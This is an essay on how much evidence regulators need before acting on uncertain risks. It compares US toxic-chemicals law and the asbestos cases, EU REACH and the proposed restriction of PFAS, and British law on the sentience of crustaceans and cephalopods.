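Asbestos should have been an easy case, because nobody seriously disputed that it causes cancer. EPA began work on a rule in 1979. According to the EPA notice, the agency's 1986 proposal discussed several options, including staged bans and a permit system. In July 1989 the agency banned most asbestos products, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and to save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted.

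The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban. The judges objected mainly that EPA had compared a near-total ban only with doing nothing. It had not worked out what labels, workplace controls or narrower bans would achieve, so it could not show that the ban was the least burdensome adequate measure. EPA had also failed to weigh the dangers of likely substitutes. Some builders would replace asbestos-cement pipe with PVC, which is made from the carcinogen vinyl chloride, and cars with asbestos-free brakes might have more accidents.

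The judges also thought some of the benefits were too small to justify the cost. Banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about a quarter of a billion dollars, and the court expected swallowed toothpicks to kill more than twice as many people over the same 13 years as those bans would save. The rule as a whole would cost much less per life saved, averaging between about $2 million and $5.5 million. Someone who favors weighing costs against benefits would probably have kept the parts that saved many lives at low cost and dropped the rest.

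On that view, the court was right to want comparisons between measures. The problem is requiring the agency to complete all of them before it can act. EPA had already spent ten years on the rule. Asbestos would have stayed on the market while the agency answered the objections, and it remained there when the agency gave up. According to Rothschild, EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the Act after 1991. Environmental groups took the ruling as proof that the Act was inadequate, but Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, disputed the criticisms made by those who wanted to rewrite the law.

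### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress did rewrite it, with support from both parties, in the Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act of 2016. The reform kept the principle that EPA must find an unreasonable risk before it restricts a chemical already on the market, but changed much of what surrounds that finding:

| Question | Act of 1976 | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When can EPA order tests? | After a finding about risk or exposure | Also when it needs data for a review, with no finding of risk |
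| Do costs affect whether a risk is unreasonable? | Yes | No |
| How do costs affect the choice of measure? | EPA must choose the least burdensome adequate one | EPA must consider costs, but must remove the unreasonable risk |
| Must EPA review existing chemicals? | No general duty or timetable | Yes, with deadlines |
| What must EPA show in court? | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |

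The reform therefore removed cost from the evidence threshold but kept it in the action rule. EPA now applies the same test of unreasonable risk to cheap and expensive products, though it may still give users of an expensive product more time to replace it. Congress had seen in the asbestos case how much delay weighing costs can cause when a court may send the analysis back to the agency. Advocates of weighing costs would still object that nobody can say whether a risk is reasonable without knowing what it would cost to remove.

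### Asbestos again, and a solvent

In March 2024 EPA used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Chemical companies sued to overturn parts of the ban, while a union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because no challenger had properly shown standing, which requires evidence that the rule injures the challenger and that a court could remedy the injury. The industry groups had addressed standing in a sentence or two of their opening brief.

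The ban stands, and Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, describes it as the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. It survived in the same court that had overturned the 1989 ban. But the judges did not examine EPA's evidence, so the ruling does not show how much evidence would have been enough.

Another panel of the same court had answered that question strictly two months earlier in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, a case about methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and industrial cleaners. In 2020 EPA had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the solvent's 53 uses and no unreasonable risk in the other six (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). EPA later replaced these findings with a single one for the whole chemical and stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment. Its 2024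 rule banned 40 uses and allowed 13 under strict controls, including an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's limit of 25.

The court threw out both the rule and the finding of risk. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges held that EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use it restricts, and that the agency lacked substantial evidence for assuming that workers go unprotected. They also questioned whether EPA had justified limits so far below OSHA's. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) concludes that EPA needs a strong record and a robust justification for dismissing any evidence in it.

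Requiring a finding for each use has some merit because exposure differs between uses. The ruling on protective equipment is harder to defend as a general rule. In its 2024 announcement, EPA reported at least 88 deaths from acute exposure since 1980, including those of some trained workers who were wearing protective equipment. Employers know what their workers wear and EPA often does not, so the side with the burden of proof on this point will often lose.

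The change of administration also makes the ruling a poor test of the best case for the rule. At the hearing in June 2025, judges asked about policies that EPA had chosen not to defend, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). The New York Attorney General (2025) and other states had filed a brief supporting the rule. In a separate case about the solvent trichloroethylene, the California Attorney General (2026) and other states argue that EPA may properly target the risk from a chemical as a whole. A different court may therefore disagree with the Fifth Circuit.

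EPA has moved towards the Fifth Circuit's position. It has proposed to abandon whole-chemical evaluations and to leave some uses and exposures out of its reviews (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, 2026). In 2026 the Senate considered an overhaul of the Act, which more than 30 scientists and health advocates opposed in August (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Congress instead passed a much smaller change, extending EPA's power to charge companies fees under the Act in a stopgap spending law signed on 2 September (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). In mid-November, Aidala thought a longer renewal of the fees was possible before the new Congress met, but that substantive changes were unlikely (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

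Judges have been more permissive where Congress worded the law more permissively. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's decision to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous under the contaminated-sites law, which covers substances that "may" present substantial danger. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*, the court read "may" to require only a possibility of danger, though the risk had to be "serious and real, not hypothesized".

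### When a demand for proof discourages research

The most damaging criticism of the significant-risk view is that it can reward companies for not studying their chemicals. Suppose velarin, which has a 40 per cent chance of damaging kidneys, will bring its maker $50 million in future sales. A conclusive study costs $3 million, and the regulator cannot act without it but will ban velarin if it finds harm. The maker keeps the full $50 million if it skips the study, but can expect only $27 million if it pays for one (60 per cent of $50 million, less the $3 million). The study would therefore cost the maker $23 million on average, of which $20 million is the expected loss of sales from a ban.

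American law adds to this incentive by requiring a company to tell EPA if it learns that its product presents a substantial risk, so a company that has not looked for risks has nothing to report. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that lawsuits often fail to counter this incentive, because people who sue must prove that the product caused their illness and have little hope of doing so if nobody has studied it.

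In the benzene case, better evidence did arrive after the Supreme Court asked for a finding of significant risk. Much of it came from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body. Its scientists followed workers at Ohio plants that made a rubber film, and in 1987 reported nine deaths from leukaemia, compared with an expected 2.7. They also estimated how much benzene each worker had breathed, which let OSHA calculate the risk at lower exposures. The researchers were publicly funded and had no stake in the result. Stevens had pointed out that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests before it could justify a lower limit, then use the results to revise the limit.

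A demand for proof therefore discourages research mainly when the company that profits from a product is the only one able to study it and no one can require it to. The 1976 Act came close to creating those conditions for thousands of chemicals. The testing powers EPA gained in 2016 can remove much of the problem if the agency has the staff and money to use them.

Requiring producers to show safety before they sell, as European registration partly does, changes the maker's calculation. The maker earns nothing from velarin without a study and can expect to earn $27 million with one, so it pays for the study. If sales were worth only $4 million, the maker could expect to lose $600,000 after paying for the study. It would then withdraw velarin untested, even though the chemical is more likely than not to be safe.

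## The case for making producers show safety: European chemical law

European chemical law is based on the view that whoever profits from a substance should supply the evidence about it. A manufacturer knows how much it sells and roughly how its customers use the product, while an authority has to ask for this information. The manufacturer can also add the cost of tests to its price. Requiring data before sale also removes the incentive to leave a chemical unstudied.

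Before 2007, European authorities did most of the work of assessing chemical safety themselves. Firms could go on selling the roughly 100,000 substances that were on the market in 1981. Under a 1993 regulation, governments picked 141 of these for priority assessment, and they had not finished assessing them when the law changed.

The REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) replaced this system. Its first article makes manufacturers, importers and users responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm health or the environment. In practice, REACH only partly reverses the burden of proof, which falls on firms at some steps and on authorities at others.

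### Registration and its limits

A firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. The principle is "no data, no market". The testing duties rise with tonnage, on the assumption that larger sales mean more exposure and more money for tests:

| Tonnes a year, per firm | Main health data added at this level |
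|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Acute poisoning, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day study of repeated doses, a screening test for effects on reproduction |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day study, a study of effects on unborn animals |
| 1,000 or more | A fuller study of reproduction, a second species for effects on the unborn, sometimes a cancer study |

At 10 tonnes or more, the firm must also assess whether its substance is safe in use. Suppose velarin's maker has a 28-day study in which rats showed no damage at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. ECHA's guidance gives default factors for converting this to a safe dose for people. The maker divides by 4 because rats have a faster metabolism, by 2.5 for other differences between the species, by 10 for differences among people and by 6 because the study was short. The combined factor of 600 gives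 a safe dose of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day. If people who sit on treated sofas absorb 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, the maker cannot call the use safe.

A 90-day study with the same result would cut the last factor from 6 to 2 and raise the safe dose to 0.15 milligrams, so the same sofas would pass. Missing evidence counts against the maker here, and better evidence may be worth paying for. (It may also reveal damage at lower doses, of course.)

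To register a chemical, firms must supply evidence that it is safe, but they don't have to convince anyone before they sell it. ECHA checks that a dossier is complete before it issues a registration number, and examines the quality of only some dossiers afterwards. If velarin's maker concludes that the product is safe, it may start selling, even if an independent toxicologist would have disagreed.

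### Where the burden returns to the authorities

Stronger controls begin with a list of "substances of very high concern". A national government, or ECHA at the European Commission's request, must show that a substance belongs there. A substance qualifies if it causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or if it persists in the environment and builds up in living things to a specified degree. An authority can list other substances on scientific evidence of "probable serious effects" that cause equivalent concern. Velarin's kidney damage could qualify it only by this last route. The authority must show that the substance is hazardous, but not that anyone is exposed to it. Once ECHA lists a substance, suppliers must tell business customers if a product contains more than 0.1 per cent of it, and consumers if they ask.

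The Commission can then make a listed substance subject to authorisation. After a set date nobody may use it without permission, and the applicant must prove that it adequately controls the risk or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In 2016 the Commission allowed continued sales of two lead chromate pigments, used in products such as road-marking paint. Sweden argued that safer alternatives were already available. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the permission because the Commission had granted it while still unsure about the alternatives, and an applicant who leaves such doubts unresolved has not met the burden of proof. The Court of Justice largely upheld that ruling in 2021.

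Restriction is the broadest power, since it can cover any substance, listed or not. To use it, the authorities must show an "unacceptable risk" that requires action across the Union, but REACH does not define "unacceptable". ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) gives an opinion on the risk, and its Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) gives one on costs, alternatives and proportionality. The Commission then drafts the measure and national governments vote on it.

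| Step | Who must supply the evidence | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The firm | The firm may not sell |
| Tests beyond the standard set | The authority shows grounds for concern, then the firm tests | Without grounds, no duty to test |
| Listing as of very high concern | The authority | No listing |
| Authorisation | The firm | Use must stop |
| Restriction | The authority | Sales continue |

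For most substances already on sale, a European regulator who wants a ban still has to justify it, much as an American one does, but the European regulator should have the firm's data to work with.

### The least evidence that precaution allows

REACH's first article also invokes the precautionary principle. In a Communication of February 2000, the Commission said that officials may rely on the principle when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. They should first obtain as complete an evaluation as possible, including a statement of what remains uncertain. Their measures should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike and take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.

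The Commission was cautious about shifting the burden of proof to producers. It noted that the law already required makers of drugs and pesticides to show that their products were safe before selling them. For other products, it thought authorities might place the burden on producers case by case, but not as a general rule. REACH went further six years later by requiring data for nearly every substance sold in quantity.

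The leading court ruling on the lower limit is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, from September 2002. It concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council, in which national ministers meet, withdrew approval for the drug. Ministers feared that bacteria in animals would develop resistance and pass it to bacteria that infect people, and that related drugs might then fail to work in those people. The EU's committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued.

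The court upheld the ban but set limits. Authorities may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture, or demand zero risk, which no product could satisfy. They may act before anyone has fully demonstrated that a risk is real or how large it is, if the scientific data available at the time adequately support it. They may reject their own committee's conclusion if they explain why and rely on evidence of at least equal scientific weight.

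Depending on the judge, evidence in any of Gee's bands from "weak" upwards could meet this test. But the ruling does require a scientific assessment that a court can read, and authorities have lost cases when that assessment contained a mistake.

### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and many other products. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled. The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment supported a weaker classification, "suspected" carcinogen, and the Commission adopted this for certain powders in 2019. Manufacturers and users challenged the classification, and the General Court annulled it in November 2022.

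The dispute concerned a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing very fine titanium dioxide. If dust fills a rat's lungs faster than its scavenger cells can clear it, the resulting inflammation may cause tumours whatever the dust consists of. RAC therefore had to judge how overloaded the rats' lungs were, which depends on the volume of the dust. RAC calculated that volume from the dust's mass and the density of single particles. But the particles clump together with empty space between them, so the same mass takes up more room. RAC might therefore have underestimated the overload and put too much trust in the study.

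The General Court also held that the classification had to reflect an intrinsic property of the substance, and that tumours caused by an excess of dust did not show one. France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals because RAC had failed to consider everything relevant to the density question. The Court of Justice did not settle the argument about intrinsic properties, which leaves authorities unsure how to classify other dusts.

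The same pigment was also assessed under food law, which requires additives to be approved, so doubts count against them. In 2021 the EU's food safety authority could not rule out that titanium dioxide damages DNA when eaten, so it no longer considered the pigment safe as an additive. The Commission banned it from food the following year. The comparison is imperfect because the two decisions involved different routes of exposure and different studies. But in both cases the side with the burden of proof lost because a question about the evidence went unanswered. That side was the authorities in the first case and the industry in the second.

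### Why authorities want to restrict PFAS as one group

The proposed restriction on PFAS, or "forever chemicals", is the largest test of this system. PFAS are synthetic substances with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in products from non-stick pans to semiconductors. Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden submitted the proposal in January 2023. It covers more than 10,000 substances, according to Halleux's *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, or around 14,000, according to the law firm CMS in *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*.

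Scientists have health data on fewer than 50 PFAS and too little data on thousands of others to judge whether they are harmful. For some of those studied, the evidence of harm is strong. Halleux lists liver damage, thyroid disease, and kidney and testicular cancer among the effects linked to PFAS with high certainty, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies one PFAS, PFOA, as carcinogenic to humans.

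One of several reasons the authorities give for not waiting is that when governments restricted the best-known PFAS, manufacturers usually switched to other PFAS about which less was known. For example, GenX replaced PFOA in making fluoropolymers, the plastics used in non-stick coatings, and is now itself on the list of substances of very high concern. A group restriction would stop firms from replacing one PFAS with another.

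Another reason to make producers show safety is the time that restrictions take. The European Court of Auditors found in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) that restricting a PFAS takes five years on average. At that pace, authorities working on 100 substances at once would need 500 years to restrict 10,000.

The most important reason is persistence. Every PFAS in the proposal either lasts a very long time in the environment or breaks down into another PFAS that does. Suppose industry releases 100 tonnes a year of a substance that loses half its mass each year. The amount in the environment levels off at about 144 tonnes, and a ban would halve it within a year. If the substance never breaks down, 5,000 tonnes will have built up after 50 years, and a ban would remove none of it. Cleanup is rarely a realistic alternative. Halleux cites research suggesting that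 removing and destroying one year's releases would probably cost more than the world's annual output of $106 trillion.

As in the earlier groundwater example, delay makes any later action less effective. The national authorities also treat emissions as a measure of risk, because concentrations will eventually exceed any safe level if the amount keeps rising.

Persistence alone does not show harm, however. Concern about any unstudied PFAS also depends on how closely it resembles the studied ones, and toxicity, mobility and build-up in the body differ across the group. A substance's breakdown products can matter as much as the substance itself. Several PFAS pesticides and refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which spreads easily through water and which treatment plants can remove only by an expensive process. In June 2026 RAC recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction,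 so concern about at least the PFAS that break down into it rests on much more than conjecture.

### What industry says, and where the proposal stands

Manufacturers object to condemning thousands of substances on evidence about a few dozen. Makers of fluoropolymers argue that their products belong in a separate group because the molecules are too large to enter living cells and too stable to react. That may be true of the finished plastic, but factories have used PFOA and GenX to make it, and Halleux names fluoropolymer plants among the common sources of badly contaminated soil and groundwater. The manufacturers' argument therefore supports controlling factories more strongly than it supports leaving fluoropolymers out altogether.

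Industry's other main argument is that the proposal could threaten the supply of essential products. According to Premium Beauty News, the European drug industry federation said it was "deeply concerned" by the committees' opinions and warned that patients could lose access to critical treatments. The proposal excludes the active ingredients of medicines, but drug makers also depend on PFAS in equipment and packaging.

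The proposal tries to deal with this through exemptions, called derogations. A general ban would apply after 18 months. Uses would get five more years if alternatives are in development, and 12 if nobody has found any or if approving them will take too long. Any use without a derogation would be banned, whether or not the authorities had assessed it. The five governments had to make the case against the group, but the burden then moves again, because in practice a firm that wants to keep a particular use has to supply evidence that it cannot do without PFAS.

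These terms also give firms an incentive to report no promising alternative, because they could get seven years more than if they reported one. Companies that sell alternatives have the opposite interest and can submit their own evidence in public consultations.

ECHA's two committees agree on a broad restriction on PFAS but differ on exemptions. In its final opinion, adopted on 2 March 2026, RAC considered a total ban the most effective way to minimise the danger and warned that exemptions would allow emissions to continue, "leading to an uncontrolled risk". If there are exemptions, RAC wants emission reporting, consumer labels and a management plan for each site. SEAC doubted that a blanket ban would be proportionate. Its draft opinion in March would have exempted pacemakers, catheters, heat pumps, air conditioners and car parts for limited periods (Weizman, 2026, *EU shouldn't ban forever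 chemicals just yet, watchdog says*). Environmental groups want few exemptions, with strict time limits, and would use precaution to settle the remaining doubts (EEB, 2026, *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"*).

The committees can both be right, because RAC considers whether the danger justifies action, while SEAC considers which action is worth its cost. American law has separated these questions in a similar way since 2016.

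SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. Formal evaluation had taken almost five and a half years, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The opinion supports a PFAS ban with specific exceptions, as Jornal de Brasília reported in *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados "químicos eternos"* (2026). The ban is not yet in force because the Commission still has to draft the restriction. The draft is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). National governments will then vote on it, and the European Parliament and the Council can object to it.

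### Missing data, costs and delay

The most serious evidence against REACH, judged by its own aims, is in a European Court of Auditors report published the day before SEAC's final opinion. EU law has not produced enough information to assess the dangers of most PFAS, and the auditors concluded that "no data, no market" has largely remained theory for these substances.

Gaps in the rules explain part of this. REACH exempts polymers from registration. It also counts tonnage per firm, so 20 firms that each sell 900 kilograms of a substance can put 18 tonnes on the market without registering it. Nobody has to register a substance such as TFA merely because it forms when other chemicals break down outdoors.

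Poor compliance explains some of the rest. When ECHA checked 286 dossiers in 2018, it found important safety information missing from 211 of them. ECHA chooses many of the dossiers it checks because it suspects gaps, so the rate for all dossiers is probably lower. A firm can usually keep selling while ECHA asks for the missing studies, which removes much of the incentive the principle was meant to create. Enforcement is also patchy. A third of the 27 member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemical law between 2020 and 2025.

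Cost was the main objection when the law was under debate. In 2003 the Commission estimated that REACH would cost the chemical industry €2.3 billion over 11 years, and suggested that the health benefits might reach €50 billion over 30 years. The second figure was illustrative, since nobody knew how much disease the new data would prevent. Industry-wide figures also don't show the effect on small producers. A test costs the same whether a firm sells 11 tonnes or 90, so firms are most likely to withdraw substances with small sales. The tonnage bands reduce this problem, but they also mean that a potent substance sold in small amounts needs few tests or none.

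For PFAS, the costs of missing harm look much larger than the costs of testing, though the estimates have wide ranges. A 2019 study for the Nordic governments estimated health-related costs across Europe at €52 billion to €84 billion a year. A 2026 study for the Commission estimated that clean-up would cost between €330 billion and €1.7 trillion by 2050. Neither figure shows how much of the damage earlier testing would have prevented.

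Slow decisions are harder to excuse. Restricting PFAS as a group avoids thousands of separate procedures, but it has put almost all the work into one very long procedure. The auditors found that authorities had begun no other PFAS restriction at EU level since the group proposal. Some governments stopped waiting and introduced their own bans. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, clothing textiles, shoes and ski wax from January 2026, and Denmark banned consumer sales of clothing and footwear containing more than a set amount of PFAS from July 2026.

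The Commission defends "a measured pace for a thorough assessment" on the grounds that it will make the restriction legally robust, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Race to defuse EU forever chemicals 'bomb'* (2026). That concern is reasonable after the titanium dioxide case, since one flawed calculation could undo years of the authorities' work. Yet every further year adds to a stock of PFAS that nobody can afford to remove. A phased restriction, starting with consumer uses that already have alternatives, would have slowed this build-up without requiring the authorities to settle the harder cases first.

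The Commission promised in its 2020 chemicals strategy to revise REACH. It planned to require registration of some polymers and more data on low-tonnage substances, and to simplify authorisation and restriction procedures, which would have addressed several of these faults. According to Halleux, the Commission had abandoned the revision by July 2026. The PFAS proposal is going ahead under the existing rules. The auditors have asked the Commission to speed up the PFAS decision by 2027 and to streamline its chemical procedures by 2029. Without a revision, it will have to make most of these improvements under the current law.

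## The case for a low evidence bar with a limited response: animal sentience law

Supporters of animal sentience laws ask lawmakers to act on modest evidence because there is no decisive test for whether an animal such as a lobster feels pain. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings, whereas European regulators can hope that further tests will show how harmful a chemical is. These laws give animals only some legal protection, and people may usually go on catching, farming and eating them.

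### Why nobody can prove sentience

Unlike humans, other mammals can't report what they feel, but they too have a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely linked to experience in humans, so almost all scientists accept that they are sentient. Birds have a brain structure with similar connections. The comparison with human brains is weaker for fish and breaks down for invertebrates, whose lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. But *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) points out that an animal with a very different brain may still have feelings, just as octopuses can see with very different eyes.

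Behaviour cannot settle whether an animal feels, since any behaviour could conceivably occur without feeling. Even a person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex, before the pain begins. Birch and colleagues conclude that proof beyond reasonable doubt is too much to ask. If a legislature required it, neither side could meet the standard, so whichever side bore the burden of proof would always lose. Crabs would stay outside the law indefinitely if the burden fell on those who want protection, and the law would have to cover sponges if it fell on those who use animals.

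British officials had already accepted part of this reasoning by 1993, when they brought the common octopus under the law on animal experiments. Their advisory committee thought the evidence "insufficient to conclude with any certainty" that cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) can suffer, but recommended giving the octopus the benefit of the doubt.

### Birch's evidence rule and action rule

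The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, turned "the benefit of the doubt" into rules that a legislature could apply. He applied the Rio wording to doubts about whether an animal is sentient, and then added two things that the Rio Declaration leaves out:

- BAR, the evidence threshold: an order of animals qualifies when "statistically significant evidence, obtained by experiments that meet normal scientific standards" shows at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species.
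- ACT, the action rule: animal protection law should include every order that meets BAR.

The decapod crustaceans form a single taxonomic order of about 15,000 species, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps. One good experiment on one crab could therefore bring all of them under legal protection.

A credible indicator has to show that the animal combines information about an injury with information about its other needs, and responds flexibly. Neither nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage, nor reflexes are enough by themselves. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel found a better candidate in hermit crabs, which were more likely to abandon their shells after an electric shock if they liked that kind of shell less. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell. Birch thinks unpleasant feelings exist to make this sort of weighing possible.

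The rule doesn't require many experiments, but it is strict about what kind of evidence counts. In 1961 the biologist Vance Tartar described how stentors, a type of single-celled organism, responded to a stream of irritating particles. Recently fed stentors tended to stay and keep feeding, while unfed ones tended to swim away. This also looks like a trade-off, but Birch treats it as a hypothesis because Tartar was reporting personal observations.

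Birch's reason for being strict about evidence is largely political. In 2005 a European scientific panel recommended protecting decapods, saying the evidence "clearly indicates" that they feel pain, which Birch considers an overstatement. The British bioscience sector replied in 2009 that "extensive studies" had found no such evidence, although few studies had been done and the latest had found some. The EU left decapods out of its 2010 directive on animal experiments. Birch hopes that a standard agreed in advance would make it harder for either side to dismiss the other's evidence.

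### Whether one experiment is enough

*Anecdotes can be evidence too* (Browning, 2017) argues that the bar is too high. Browning would also accept repeated, independent observations by keepers and researchers who know a species well. People had long told stories about clever octopuses, but octopuses did badly in laboratory tests, perhaps because the tests did not interest them. Between 2005 and 2011, European researchers published at least 370 papers on cephalopod studies whose methods could cause pain. Between 2013 and 2015, after EU protection began, they conducted no such invasive studies. Browning thinks that lawmakers could have prevented much of this suffering if they had trusted the anecdotes. Her example is strong, but she chose it knowing that experiments had since supported the stories. Lawmakers have to judge anecdotes before such experiments are done, when stories about octopuses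 may look no better than stories about single-celled stentors.

Rachael Brown (2017), in *Not statistically significant, but still scientific*, worries about species for which scientists have several weak findings that all point towards sentience but no single significant one, which can easily happen when researchers have only a few captive animals to study. Birch declined to change BAR because he saw no clear way to say how much weak evidence would be enough. But if the weak findings come from experiments, there is a statistical way to decide. Suppose three independent experiments each give a result that chance alone would match or beat 10 per cent of the time. None passes the usual 5 per cent test. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling such results, gives a combined figure of about 3 per cent, which does. The method is reliable only if researchers also publish experiments that find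 no effect.

Jon Mallatt and Culum Brown found the bar too low and wanted at least two indicators, as Birch reports in his reply, *Refining the precautionary framework* (Birch, 2017). Requiring two reduces the risk of being misled by false positives. If laboratories run ten experiments on an order of animals with none of the indicators, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive but only a 9 per cent chance of two or more. In crab research, two early studies seemed to show that opiates dull the response to harm, but a 2011 experiment with morphine on another species did not confirm this, and the drugs may just have left the earlier crabs unable to move. Even for evidence of trade-offs, the 2021 review gave hermit crabs and their relatives only a "medium" rating.

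As a compromise, Birch amended ACT. If an order's status is disputed, or it has only one indicator, a government may fund urgent research and review the case soon afterwards. If the research finds nothing significant either way, the government should lean towards protection. Birch also made three other changes or clarifications. BAR can now cover an unstudied order if two related orders qualify and evolutionary evidence makes its sentience likely. Under ACT, governments should include cost-effective welfare measures in every law that affects the animals, from food production to recreation. Officials can also no longer use a disputed experiment as a reason to drop the subject for decades.

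In *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments*, Klein (2017) doubts that such general rules can produce laws detailed enough to be proportionate. He also repeats Sunstein's charge that precaution contradicts itself, since research on decapods might harm the animals but help to cure cancer. Birch replies that his rules neither forbid nor require such research, because they only bring decapods under animal welfare law. This answers the charge, but only because ACT requires so little. A legislature considering an expensive measure would still have to decide what "cost-effective" means, because the rules do not define it.

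Another commentator, Yew-Kwang Ng, argued that treating a sentient animal as an object is a far worse mistake than the reverse, so a very low probability of sentience should be enough to justify protection. Birch is sympathetic. But using the break-even formula requires measuring a crab's suffering and a fishing company's costs in the same unit, and nobody has a convincing way to convert one into the other. A fixed evidence threshold lets a government begin protecting animals without that conversion.

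### The eight criteria of 2021

The British government commissioned the 2021 review to help it decide which invertebrates its welfare laws should cover. Birch led the team, which included Browning, and it drew on more than 300 studies. The team replaced the single indicator with eight criteria and rated its confidence that each group of animals meets each one:

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Caridean shrimps | Penaeid shrimps |
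|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Painkillers or similar chemicals, including the animal's own, alter its response to harm | High | Very high | Medium | Medium |
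| 5. Trade-offs between harm and reward | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| 6. Flexible protection of an injured part | Very high | Very high | Medium | Low |
| 7. Learning to link harm with other events, or new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Low | Low |
| 8. Seeking out painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| **Criteria rated high or very high** | **7** | **5** | **2** | **1** |

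A "very high" rating means that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that the animals meet the criterion. "High" means that the reviewers were convinced despite some remaining doubt, and "medium" means that they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" means that there is little evidence either way, so it does not suggest that the animals fail the criterion.

Only "high" and "very high" ratings count towards the total. Seven or eight such ratings make "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six "strong", three or four "substantial", and two "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely".

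True crabs, the group that includes shore crabs, score on criteria 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, just enough for "strong", the grade at which the team says the law should regard an animal as sentient. If later studies cast enough doubt on the learning experiments to lower the learning rating to "medium", crabs would fall to "substantial". The team would still consider protection reasonable at that grade for some animals, such as those with better-studied relatives. A good study of crabs' nerve pathways could bring them back to five criteria. The failed morphine experiment weakens the case less than it might have under an influential 1991 list of criteria, which included opioid receptors, because many other chemicals can count towards criterion 4.

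The evidence of sentience is "very strong" for octopuses but only "some" for caridean shrimps, although the review's foreword calls the evidence for these shrimps "substantial". Penaeid shrimps, which include commercially farmed species, are in the lowest grade. Since nobody has shown that they lack the other traits, the scale classes their sentience as unknown.

The team nevertheless recommended protecting all decapods and all cephalopods. It argued that low scores mostly reflect a lack of research, and that the law already protects every mammal on evidence that comes largely from laboratory rats. This is a fair reply to demands for separate proof for each of 15,000 species. It is less convincing for penaeid shrimps, because the reviewers had low confidence even that these animals have the brain regions in criterion 2, so including them carries a higher risk of protecting animals that are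 not sentient.

The scale also counts every criterion equally, although the reviewers consider the eighth much stronger evidence than the first. They avoided numerical weights because any set would be somewhat arbitrary. Equal weights are no less arbitrary, but they make the result easy to check.

### What the 2022 Act requires

The government announced on 19 November 2021 that it would extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to decapods and cephalopods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The minister, Zac Goldsmith, said the science was "now clear" that these animals can feel pain, which is more than the reviewers had claimed. Surge's *UK declares shellfish sentient but with "no direct impact" on industry* reported that the change would have "no direct impact" on the shellfish industry.

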